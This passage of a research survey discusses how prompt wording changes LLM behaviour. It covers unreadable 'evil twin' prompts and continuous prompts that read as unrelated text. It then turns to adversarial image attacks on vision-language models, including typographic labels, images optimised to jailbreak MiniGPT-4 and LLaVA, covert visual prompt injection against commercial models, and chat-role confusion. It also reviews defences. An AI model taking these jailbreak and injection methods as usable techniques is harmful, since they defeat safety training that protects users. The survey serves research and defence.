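Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes in how a model combines words. Their score $v$ is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. For a set of words $S$, the interaction is

$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(x_{S'})$$

where $x_{S'}$ is the input with every word outside $S'$ masked. Take the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. Suppose the score is 0 with both words masked, 0.1 with either word visible and 2 with both. The interaction between them is

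$$2-0.1-0.1+0=1.8$$

Each word contributes 0.1 by itself and the pair contributes another 1.8, for a total of 2. Leave-one-out would give each word 1.9, without showing that nearly all of the effect comes from the pair.

The interactions always add up to the model's output, for every possible choice of masked words. This is an algebraic identity that would also hold for a table of random numbers, although Qin and colleagues present it as a guarantee of faithfulness. A better reason to take the interactions seriously is that they could closely reproduce the outputs on all the masked inputs using only the largest 3% to 5% of interactions, which would not happen with random numbers.

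In one of their examples, the model has to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed its choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model apparently still connected laying with eggs, but no longer used the combination that identified the right animal.

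When two templates led to different answers, about half of the salient interactions (those above a tenth of the largest) changed sign. Another 42.6% to 47.4% kept their sign but more than doubled or shrank by more than half, and only 2.7% to 6.8% stayed stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions were unstable, with 60% to 80% unstable in the cases Qin and colleagues examined individually. Two prompts can therefore produce the same answer through quite different combinations of words, which a test of outputs alone would miss.

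A change of sign can mean little, because an interaction that is strong under one template may be close to zero under the other, as in the example of the dogs, and the sign of a value near zero is not very informative. If the effects under the two templates were unrelated, with positive and negative effects equally common, half would differ in sign by chance.

To score the comparison, Qin and colleagues divided each interaction's change by its average size under the two templates, then averaged the results over the salient interactions. An interaction that keeps its value scores 0, and one that changes sign always scores 2. They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. Scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Models with lower scores gave more consistent answers.

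No model family was consistently the least sensitive. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were nearly always less sensitive than their base models, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Dense models, which use all their parameters on every input, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through a selection of subnetworks. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and for most models the first example made the biggest difference.

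All four mainly stabilised interactions among only a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable and improved little, which Qin and colleagues take as evidence that models represent complex patterns unreliably. Arithmetic could explain part of this result, because an interaction between two words combines four scores, while one among ten words combines 1,024. If each score shifts slightly and independently, the typical error is twice that of a single score for two words and 32 times for ten.

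### Which part of the prompt matters

Qin and colleagues changed the template around a fixed question. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) divided long prompts into five components and altered one at a time. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on medical questions, translation, password checking and programming. The table shows the average attack success rate. An attack succeeded if it led to a wrong answer, a poor translation or faulty code.

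| Component altered | Symbols inserted | Synonyms | Words deleted | Sentence rewritten | Whole component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive (the task itself) | 60.4% | 59.7% | 61.3% | 59.9% | 84.7% |
| Additional information | 54.8% | 55.2% | 55.5% | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| Examples | 52.7% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Output format | 52.8% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Role ("You are a medical expert") | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.1% | 53.0% | 53.4% |
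| Control group | 54.2% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 61.4% |

The directive was the most vulnerable component, but the highest rate came from removing it entirely, and a model can be expected to fail at a task it hasn't been given. The other edits to the directive raised the rate by only five to seven percentage points over the control group, in which Zheng and colleagues altered no meaningful component.

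Changes to the role, format or examples nearly always had lower success rates than the control group, although Zheng and colleagues describe the control group's rates as the lowest. More than half of the control attempts counted as successes, so most of the successes in the table probably have little to do with the component altered. They also concluded that changes to meaning do more harm than changes to surface form, but the success rates for inserting symbols, substituting synonyms and rewriting sentences, averaged over the five components, differed by less than one point.

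Models that accept images are also sensitive to the words around a question. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tried 61 prompts on ten multimodal models from the period of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without changing the images, videos, questions or answer choices. Accuracy shifted by up to 15% for some prompts and models, whereas repeated runs of the open models on one benchmark varied by less than 0.3 percentage points.

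Shifts of this size can change which model appears better. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images from 30 subjects, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o by 58.3% to 53.5% with the simplest prompt. But GPT-4o led by 57.8% to 57.0% when scores were averaged over all the prompts except the best and worst tenth.

Ismithdeen and colleagues found the two closed models more sensitive than the open ones, and attributed this to more thorough training in following instructions. That seems to conflict with Qin and colleagues' finding that such training makes models more stable. But many of the 61 prompts change what the model is supposed to do. An instruction to act as a careless student who often misreads the question roughly halved the closed models' accuracy. Other prompts include a hint that a particular option may be correct. A model that follows instructions well should react to these prompts but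 ignore a change in capitalization, which would explain part of the difference.

Obedience to instructions does not explain all of the variation in the closed models' accuracy, because they also reacted to superficial changes to the prompt. In every category of prompt, their accuracy varied by more than the median across all models and categories. This includes the three categories that changed only the option labels, the position of the instruction, or the spelling and grammar, in which at least half of the open models did not exceed the median. The overall spread in *Promptception* therefore combines prompt sensitivity in the strict sense with ordinary obedience to instructions.

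### Vectors that read as something else

Conversely, a prompt can work even though its apparent meaning is wrong or missing. *AutoPrompt* had shown in 2020 that odd trigger phrases could help a model classify film reviews. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) studied continuous prompts, vectors that are adjusted freely during training and placed next to the input embeddings. One way to interpret such a prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding matches it best.

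They tested this by training prompts to do one task while reading as something else. For a prompt $p$ of $L$ vectors and a chosen text with embeddings $e$, they minimised

$$\ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\|p-e\|_2^2}{L}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the task and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the text pulls on the vectors. They used GPT-2 on five classification tasks and 62 unrelated texts, including instructions for other tasks and a piece of computer code. For film reviews, average accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.4% for prompts trained without a chosen text, and the nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy while reading as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

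Prompts that read as a correct description of the task were about 1.5% less accurate on average than unrestricted prompts, much the same drop as with irrelevant texts.

This is possible because many vectors share the same nearest word. If two words have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vectors (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.5) are both closer to the first word, but the model's later layers can produce very different outputs from them. Khashabi and colleagues created the mismatch deliberately, so their results don't show how often it arises by itself. They do show that the nearest words don't reliably explain what a continuous prompt does. A company could therefore present a biased prompt to its customers as a harmless sentence.

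### Unreadable twins of ordinary prompts

Continuous prompts are not text, and nobody could type one into a chat window. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for real strings that were unreadable but worked like ordinary requests. They sampled 100 replies $d_1,\dots,d_n$ to a normal prompt and searched for another prompt $p$ that made the same replies as likely as possible:

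$$\max_p\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i\mid p)$$

This approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two prompts, which is the average drop in the log-probability of a reply when the new prompt replaces the original. The search method was greedy coordinate gradient, which is also used to find adversarial suffixes, but here the target was whole replies instead of an agreeable opening.

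For "Describe the star formation process", the search produced a string containing "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4 read the same replies and guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. A typical reply to the original was about 80 times less likely under the garbled prompt and about 12 million times less likely under the readable one. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it found a closer match than the guess for 92 of 100 prompts. The search was optimised to reduce divergence and GPT-4 was not, so the comparison is weak evidence of which prompt a person would find more useful.

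These twins transferred well. Melamed and colleagues built them on Vicuna, tested them on other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original request. Of 100 twins, 75 received the top rating on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 on Vicuna-7B. Adversarial suffixes transfer much less reliably. One likely reason is that the twins often keep recognisable pieces of the request, such as "stars", which any model trained on English can use.

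To test whether the model responds to only a few keywords in an unreadable prompt, Melamed and colleagues replaced individual tokens with a token that stands for unknown text. This generally changed the output more than the same replacements did in ordinary prompts, so the strange tokens mattered too.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found that not every token in an unreadable prompt is needed. They built 208 ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, an open model, produce an exact continuation, then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could remove about a fifth of all tokens, often digits, punctuation or scraps of code. The search has to fill a fixed number of places, so some of its tokens are probably padding.

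The last token was almost never removable. Most pairs of adjacent tokens inside the prompts never occurred in the model's training data, but the pair of the last token and the first word of the continuation was about as common as pairs in ordinary text. So part of an unreadable prompt's effect comes from ending on a word that naturally leads into the reply.

Rakotonirina and colleagues next tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens in turn. For 76.4% of the remaining tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. Some could be replaced only by closely related tokens, such as "Tehran" by "Iran", while others had hundreds of unrelated substitutes. On average, 303 of the 10,000 worked, or about 3%. This fits the earlier result, because a token can have many working substitutes and still be very sensitive to a replacement chosen without regard to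 the token's function.

### How much meaning survives

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether unreadable text could convey facts as well as requests. They shuffled a passage's words and added exclamation marks, then used a gradient-guided search to change tokens until Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B were likely to translate the result back into the original.

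Other models then answered normal questions about these passages. SynContextQA consists of facts about invented things, so that models cannot answer from memory, and SimGSM8K consists of 100 easy arithmetic problems. The figures are averages over five models that the search had not used, including GPT-4o.

| Form of the passage | SynContextQA | SimGSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
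| Unreadable text after the search | 80% | 54% |

The middle row is needed to interpret the last one, because many of the original words survive in the unreadable versions, and models could answer about half of the first set of questions from shuffled words alone. But the search added 26 to 27 percentage points on models it had never used, so it must have restored information lost in shuffling, perhaps about which words belong together. The remaining gap on arithmetic, where relations between quantities matter more, suggests that the search restored only part of it.

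Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers after making the instructions unreadable. These models won between 47.13% and 52.22% of direct comparisons with models trained on shortened but readable instructions. Duan and colleagues conclude that models can learn to follow instructions by training on unreadable ones.

A control experiment weakens that conclusion. On one test of common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57.9% after training on unreadable instructions, 53.0% after training on readable ones, and 60.4% after training with the instructions left blank. At least on that test, the model could have learned what it needed from the answers alone. The question-answering results are better evidence that unreadable text carries meaning, because in that task the model needs the passage to answer.

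## Attacks on language models through images, and when they transfer, 2021 to 2026

Words can also reach a model as part of a picture. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) stuck a label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with captions, classified the apple as an iPod. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, called this a typographic attack. Photographs of handwritten words often fooled CLIP too. Like the toaster sticker of 2017, a typographic attack works on real objects, but it takes only pen and paper rather than a computed pattern.

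Goh and colleagues also offered an explanation for the attack. While studying individual neurons in CLIP, they found some that respond to the same concept in several forms. One responds to pictures of Spider-Man and also to the written word "spider". If a written word activates the same neurons as the thing it names, a label can stand in for the thing. As with the SNLI triggers, this finding was enough to suggest a working perturbation without a gradient search. The explanation doesn't cover why the word outweighed the apple, which was also clearly visible.

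### Images that make a model comply

By 2023, open chat models were using CLIP and similar networks as their image encoders. Carlini and colleagues, whose text searches had mostly failed on Vicuna, attacked four of these models through images. They used gradients to alter the pixels until the model was likely to begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. The attack worked every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4.

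The search could change the pixels without limit, but small changes were enough. LLaVA required the smallest changes, with an average distance of 0.86 between the original and altered images, compared with 2.51 to 3.91 for the other models. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, although these distances differ by a factor of only three to five.

The result proves that some sequence of input vectors makes the language model produce the phrase, but not that any typed text would. Carlini and colleagues based their conjecture that a better text search would succeed partly on this result.

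At about the same time, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for a single image that would make a model comply with many different requests. They collected 66 derogatory sentences $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and searched for an image that made all of them likely, with no request present:

$$\min_{\hat x\in\mathcal B}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p(y_i\mid\hat x)$$

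Here $\mathcal B$ is the set of images the attacker may use. Some searches allowed any image, while others had to stay close to a photograph of a panda. Qi and colleagues then gave MiniGPT-4 the resulting images with 40 harmful instructions and judged ten replies to each by hand. For comparison, they used the search method from *AutoPrompt* with the same objective to find 32 text tokens, which take up as many positions as an image does in MiniGPT-4.

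| Kind of request | Unaltered photograph | Altered image, tightest limit | Altered image, no limit | Text found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences insulted particular groups and the human race. None dealt with disinformation or crime, yet the images raised compliance with those requests too. The text, by contrast, halved compliance with requests about violence and crime. Even with the unaltered photograph, MiniGPT-4 complied with about half the requests in two categories, so it was not a hard target. A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had more thorough safety training, was also vulnerable. When Qi and colleagues gave it sentences chosen to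 provoke toxic continuations, an altered image raised the share of toxic replies from 9.2% to 52.3%.

Qi and colleagues compare their method to prompt tuning, in which a few examples are enough to find an input that adapts a frozen model to a new task. On this view, the image adapts the model to a general task of being harmful, and the 66 sentences are the examples. This explanation fits the spread of harmful behavior to other topics, but they did not test it by looking inside the model.

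### Why pixels are easier to search than words

The text search took about 12 times as much computation as the image search, but it still ended with a higher loss than the image search with the tightest limit. Qi and colleagues' explanation is that there are far more possible images than texts. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 values with 256 settings each, which allows about $10^{362{,}507}$ images. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows only $10^{128}$ combinations.

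The number of possible images explains less than it seems to, because each image reaches the language model as just 32 vectors, so a great many images must have nearly the same effect. A larger space is also no easier to search without a guide to where to look, and the gradient is a much better guide for small changes in pixel values than for token swaps.

Part of the gap probably came from the text search methods of the time, which greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) soon surpassed. Qi and colleagues had warned that a better text search might narrow it.

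### What later attacks change, and what they are for

Images soon dominated research on attacks against multimodal models. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involved images or video. They sorted the works by the attacker's aim: 20 tried to cause wrong outputs, 21 to get past safety training, 14 to take control of what the model does, and 11 to corrupt its training. (One work counts twice.)

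Some image attacks aim only to make a model answer wrongly. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who posts altered pictures online, where a model may read them alongside other people's. The attacker can't control how many pictures the model sees or in what order. For example, a user might ask which of four pictures contain a dog when only two of them have been altered.

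LAMP, by Ishmam and colleagues, learns a small set of universal perturbations on one open model for use against others. The search is designed to find perturbations that make the correct answer less likely and draw the model's attention from the text and unaltered pictures to the altered pictures. They call this effect contagious, because an altered picture can then disturb how the model reads the others. Another term in the search objective weakens the link between each picture and its number in the prompt, so that the attack doesn't depend on the order of the pictures. They report higher success rates than earlier methods on several tasks and models.

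The aim can also be confusion. Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, altered screenshots of a web page to make a model as uncertain as possible about its next token. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The entropy is 0.17 if one of four tokens has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and 1.39 if all four are equally likely. The best search raised the entropy of the four open models it used to an average of about five times the baseline when there was no limit on the change to the image, and to about 2.3 times when the change was invisible. The models then claimed not to see an image, switched language, repeated themselves or described things that weren't there. Hoscilowicz and Janicki suggest that website owners could use such images to keep AI agents away.

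Visible text in an image is still the most direct way to control what a model writes, because the text can state the desired reply. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe a trade-off in which people can see such text, but invisible changes to pixels usually give less control over the exact reply. They combined the two methods by laying very faint text over an image and adding a perturbation that strengthens the text's effect. They aimed to make a model write a chosen sentence, such as a suggestion to search for a website.

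Other attacks change the layout of the input but not the picture or the request. Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, confused the roles of user and assistant in the chat template and moved the image elsewhere in the prompt. These changes led several vision-language models to give harmful replies, and combining them made the attack stronger. Shayegani and colleagues trace the weakness to safety training that focuses on the assistant's replies and uses a single fixed layout.

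Based on that explanation, the researchers trained a model on harmful and harmless requests in many altered layouts. The attacks then succeeded less often, and the model lost little general ability. This result supports the explanation, although training on an attack often reduces its success whatever the cause.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Early results suggested that image attacks might transfer between models. When Qi and colleagues tried their images on models other than those used to create them, the share of toxic continuations rose by 8.7 to 23.3 percentage points. But these figures are for the most effective of four images for each pair of models. They also measure how often models continued provocative sentences in a toxic way, which is different from complying with harmful requests.

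In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They searched for images that made a model likely to give helpful answers to a whole set of harmful requests, then used Claude 3 Opus to score the replies to new requests. An image built on one model always jailbroke that model but had almost no effect on any other. This held whether or not the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training.

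Attacking several models at once is a standard way to improve transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized single images against groups of eight models, and each image jailbroke all eight. Optimization took about as many steps as for one model and reached the same loss. But the images failed on every model outside the group, so an image can jailbreak eight models without relying on anything they share with a ninth.

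They then looked for conditions under which attacks would transfer. Four models started from identical components and learned from overlapping data. An image built on one of them scored 87.5% on that model and between 40% and 60% on the other three, up from about 15% without the attack. Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. An image built after one pass through the data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% for an image without any attack.

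Image jailbreaks did not transfer at all between two models that started out identical but followed different training schedules. One schedule trained the join between encoder and language model first and then both parts together, while the other trained both together from the start. Attacks on eight very similar models transferred to a ninth, with scores close to the maximum, except when the ninth had followed the two-stage schedule. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

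This was puzzling because altered images transfer between classifiers, and adversarial suffixes transfer between at least some language models.

### Two networks that compute the same thing

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an answer: attacks on the data that models share can transfer, but attacks on a model's private representations can't, unless the models happen to arrange their representations alike. Their argument starts with a network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and takes a weighted sum of it:

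$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

A second network transforms the representation by an invertible matrix and adjusts the weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x)\qquad\qquad\tilde w=Q^\top w$$

The two adjustments cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, the effect on both is therefore identical:

$$\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x+\delta)=w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x+\delta)=w\cdot\phi(x+\delta)$$

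Now suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, but the second network's output changes by

$$\tilde w\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

For example, let $w$ be (3, 4) and $\delta$ be (0.6, 0.8). The first output rises by 5. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta$ is (−0.8, 0.6), and the second output changes by 3 × (−0.8) + 4 × 0.6 = 0. The same perturbation has its full effect on only the first network, even though no test of their inputs and outputs could tell the networks apart.

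Gupta and colleagues define the transfer ratio $R$ as the change in the second output divided by the change in the first. For the most effective perturbation of a given length, $R$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection in $H$ dimensions, $R$ is positive half the time and negative half the time, and its average size is about

$$\mathbb E\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

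For the 4,096-dimensional vectors in Qwen3.5-9B, this is about 1.2%. A perturbation that moves the first output by 100 would typically move the second by little more than 1, in either direction. The chance of it moving the second by even 10 is below three in a billion. The average size of the effect halves when the number of dimensions quadruples. Gupta and colleagues describe the size as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but only the chance of strong transfer falls that fast.

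### Tests on classifiers, soft prompts and vision-language models

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues tested the argument on ten image classifiers that they trained from different random starting points but otherwise identically. Universal perturbations of the pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on those used to find them. Perturbations of the activations at an inner layer worked on the classifiers used to find them but much worse on the others. Of these, perturbations at the first layer tested transferred best, perhaps because the networks had diverged least by that point. Using more classifiers to find the perturbations didn't help.

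For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts (also called continuous prompts). They trained 80 vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then placed those vectors in front of requests to other models that use vectors of the same length. This mostly did not make the other models' replies more harmful. They list as a limitation of this test that training soft prompts gave very uneven results from one run to the next.

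Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers. On a second measure, which ignores rotations, some pairs from different developers scored as high as 0.99. These results fit the argument well, because they suggest that separately developed models can have representations with a similar overall structure that point in different directions.

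The test on 16 vision-language models gives the argument less support. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to build suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and transfer seemed stronger between models with the same type of language model. The image encoder made little difference, which is unsurprising because the models received no images. Without images, they are just language models, so the experiment mainly repeats earlier work on suffix transfer between text models. It confirms that text attacks can succeed where image attacks failed on models of the same family, but it doesn't show why.

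### Pixels are shared inputs too

An altered image gives every vision-language model the same pixels, so altering it counts as an attack on shared data under Gupta and colleagues' definition. Their derivation predicts that such attacks transfer perfectly between models that compute the same function. They argue, however, that text is the real data for these models and that an image acts more like a disturbance of the models' activations. This is an analogy that doesn't follow from their derivation. Each image classifier also turns pixels into its own internal representations, yet attacks transfer between classifiers.

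The derivation supports a narrower claim, because it assumes that the two networks agree on every input, including altered ones. Vision-language models may agree on ordinary photographs, where training has taught them similar answers, but disagree on strange images that training never covered. A change to the input would then transfer only if both models responded to that change in the same way.

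The join between encoder and language model seems to be one place where models' representations diverge. Gupta and colleagues compared how different models represented the same 100 pictures. Just after the join, no two models had similar representations. By the final layer, models with the same type of language model had become similar again. Changes to pixels did not transfer between models, but attacks did transfer when the researchers bypassed the encoder and join and altered the image vectors directly. This result is the reverse of the rule in its simplest form, though it fits the condition that the representations must align.

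The join between the image encoder and the language model can't be the only reason transfer fails. In 2024 Javier Rando and colleagues found that image jailbreaks also didn't transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start instead of attaching a separate encoder to a language model. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Chameleon models also represent images too differently from one another for jailbreaks to transfer, but they didn't test this.

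### Image attacks that reach closed models

By 2026 there was good evidence that some altered images transfer, even to closed models. Ding and colleagues reported that earlier attacks that made a model describe a different picture had succeeded more than 90% of the time, including on GPT-4o. Their own attack used only open image encoders. For captions, they counted an attack as successful if the model described an image containing the target text or replied with the target sentence itself. For questions, the target was the answer "None of the above".

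| What counted as success | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption describes an image of the target text | 81% | 56% | 79% | 8% |
| Caption gives the target sentence | 74% | 53% | 81% | 7% |
| Answer to a question matches the target | 82% | 58% | 79% | 2% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the figures come from 100 images per task. On 1,000 images, the success rate for getting the target sentence as a caption was 64.7% for GPT-4o, 54.4% for GPT-5 and 73.2% for Gemini 2.5. The test for success was lenient, since a reply counted if a language model rated its similarity to the target above 0.3. GPT-4o's captions averaged only 0.34 against the target sentence, so many of the successes must have been partial. The answers to questions matched their targets much more closely, averaging 0.82.

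These results don't contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues, because getting a model to produce a harmless preset sentence is a different aim from getting it to comply with harmful requests. Ding and colleagues altered each image so that open encoders represented it much like a picture of the target words. Success on GPT-4o fell from 81% to 27% without this step, but only to 66% without the faint text. The attack therefore resembles the iPod label in a form that people can hardly see. This may also explain why it transfers, since different models can all recognize written words, and their encoders probably use similar features to represent them.

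Schaeffer and colleagues' search instead ran through the whole model and favoured anything that made compliance more likely, including quirks of one model's language model or of the part connecting it to the image encoder. Crawford and colleagues had made a similar distinction in image classifiers, between attacks that use patterns many networks share and attacks that exploit one network's faults. This distinction would explain both sets of results, but none of these studies tested it directly. A fair test would run both kinds of search with the same harmless sentence as the target and try the resulting images on the same set of models. The explanation would also need to account for Claude 4.5, which resisted nearly every attempt. Outsiders can't tell whether its encoder, its training or a separate filter was responsible.

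The confusion attack transferred to closed models only when the change to the image was obvious. With no limit on the perturbation, GPT-5.1 described the altered screenshot as a soccer match, and three other closed models invented scenes. Gemini 3.0 identified the image as noise, and Grok 4 refused the request as a jailbreak attempt. When the change was invisible, the closed models described the web page correctly. Hoscilowicz and Janicki compared their images with random noise only on open models, so it is unclear how much the search, rather than noise alone, confused the closed models.

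### Robust encoders and random noise

Adversarial training had made image classifiers more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested whether a robust image encoder would have the same effects on LLaVA. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions, and answers by accuracy. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions, under a strong white-box attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

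| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Classifier with adversarial training on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Encoder with adversarial training on images and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
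| The same, plus adversarial training of the join and language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE keeps its representations close to those of the original CLIP so that developers can swap it into an existing model. Malik and colleagues think this restriction limits how robust it can become. The encoder that did best had undergone adversarial training on a very large collection of captioned images, and Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA around it from the start. The ImageNet classifier had undergone adversarial training without captions, and it did poorly even on clean images. It was also smaller and trained on less data, so the missing captions may not be the only reason.

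Adversarial training of the rest of the model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, it cut the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and gave no protection against the strong attack. Updating the robust encoder during this training lowered the score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Both results suggest that the weakness lies largely in the image features, and that a language model can't learn to compensate for features that an attacker controls. Malik and colleagues also report that their robust models gave far fewer toxic replies to image jailbreaks, although the models weren't trained against jailbreaks.

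Another defence, which takes much less computation, is to disturb the image before it reaches the model. Qi and colleagues added noise to their altered images and had an image generator reconstruct a clean picture. For the image with no limit on its changes, the share of toxic continuations fell from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, slightly below the 34.8% for the unaltered photograph. The least visible changes, made under the tightest limit, were the hardest to remove, and the share fell from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on the amount of noise.

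Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to images, without reconstructing them, raised the performance of an ordinary LLaVA under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The noise barely affected performance on clean images. The benefit remained when the attacker expected noise and searched for a perturbation that worked on average over many noisy copies. Telling the model in its prompt that the image might be altered made little difference.

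Malik and colleagues attribute the effect to the instability of the attacked features. Adding noise moved the representation of an attacked image much further than that of a clean one. The attacked image's cosine similarity to the clean image rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so noise undid only part of the damage. In the robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95 and noise hardly changed it. Noise also failed to protect the model against attackers who knew the whole defence and adapted to it, so the researchers recommend it only where the attacker doesn't know how the image is processed before it reaches the model.

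## What an image changes inside a vision-language model, 2024 to 2026

Even a blank image can weaken a model's refusals. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave vision-language models 750 harmful instructions as text alone, with a blank image, and with a picture related to the harmful part of the request. The table shows attack success rates, as judged by a classifier trained on human feedback.

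| Model | Text alone | Blank image | Related picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.13% | 54.13% | 68.13% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.67% | 34.00% | 43.87% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.80% | 8.80% | 23.47% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.00% | 23.33% | 30.67% |
| GPT-4V | 4.80% | 3.87% | 7.20% |

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the increase for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a blank image as 28.13%. This almost certainly means percentage points, because the rate in the table rises by 28.00 points, a relative increase of 107%.

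Li and colleagues attributed the harmful replies partly to the training that teaches a language model to use images, because models with more parameters updated in that training gave more harmful replies. MiniGPT-v2 fits this explanation, since its language model complied with only 0.13% of the instructions before that training. But LLaVA-1.5 complied with 26.13% on text alone, compared with 28.93% for its original language model, so the training can't explain its results unless the image also had an effect.

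The blank-image effect looks much smaller in newer models. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested images on four of them, including Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A blank image raised the average attack success rate from 34.77% to 36.96%, and pictures of noise or nature raised it by less than one percentage point. Relevant images had more effect. A picture of danger added 8.45 points, and a document that seemed to authorise the request added 12.96. The blank image may have had less effect than in the 2024 test because the prompts already used jailbreak wording, such as a fictional story.

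### Does the model miss the harm?

One explanation is that an image stops the model from distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, plotted the last-layer activations of three vision-language models and of the language models they were built on. Activations for safe and unsafe instructions formed separate groups in the language models, and mostly stayed separate in the vision-language models when the input was text alone. When the input included images, the groups mixed. They concluded that training on images had left the models' safety training largely intact, and that images in the input undermined it.

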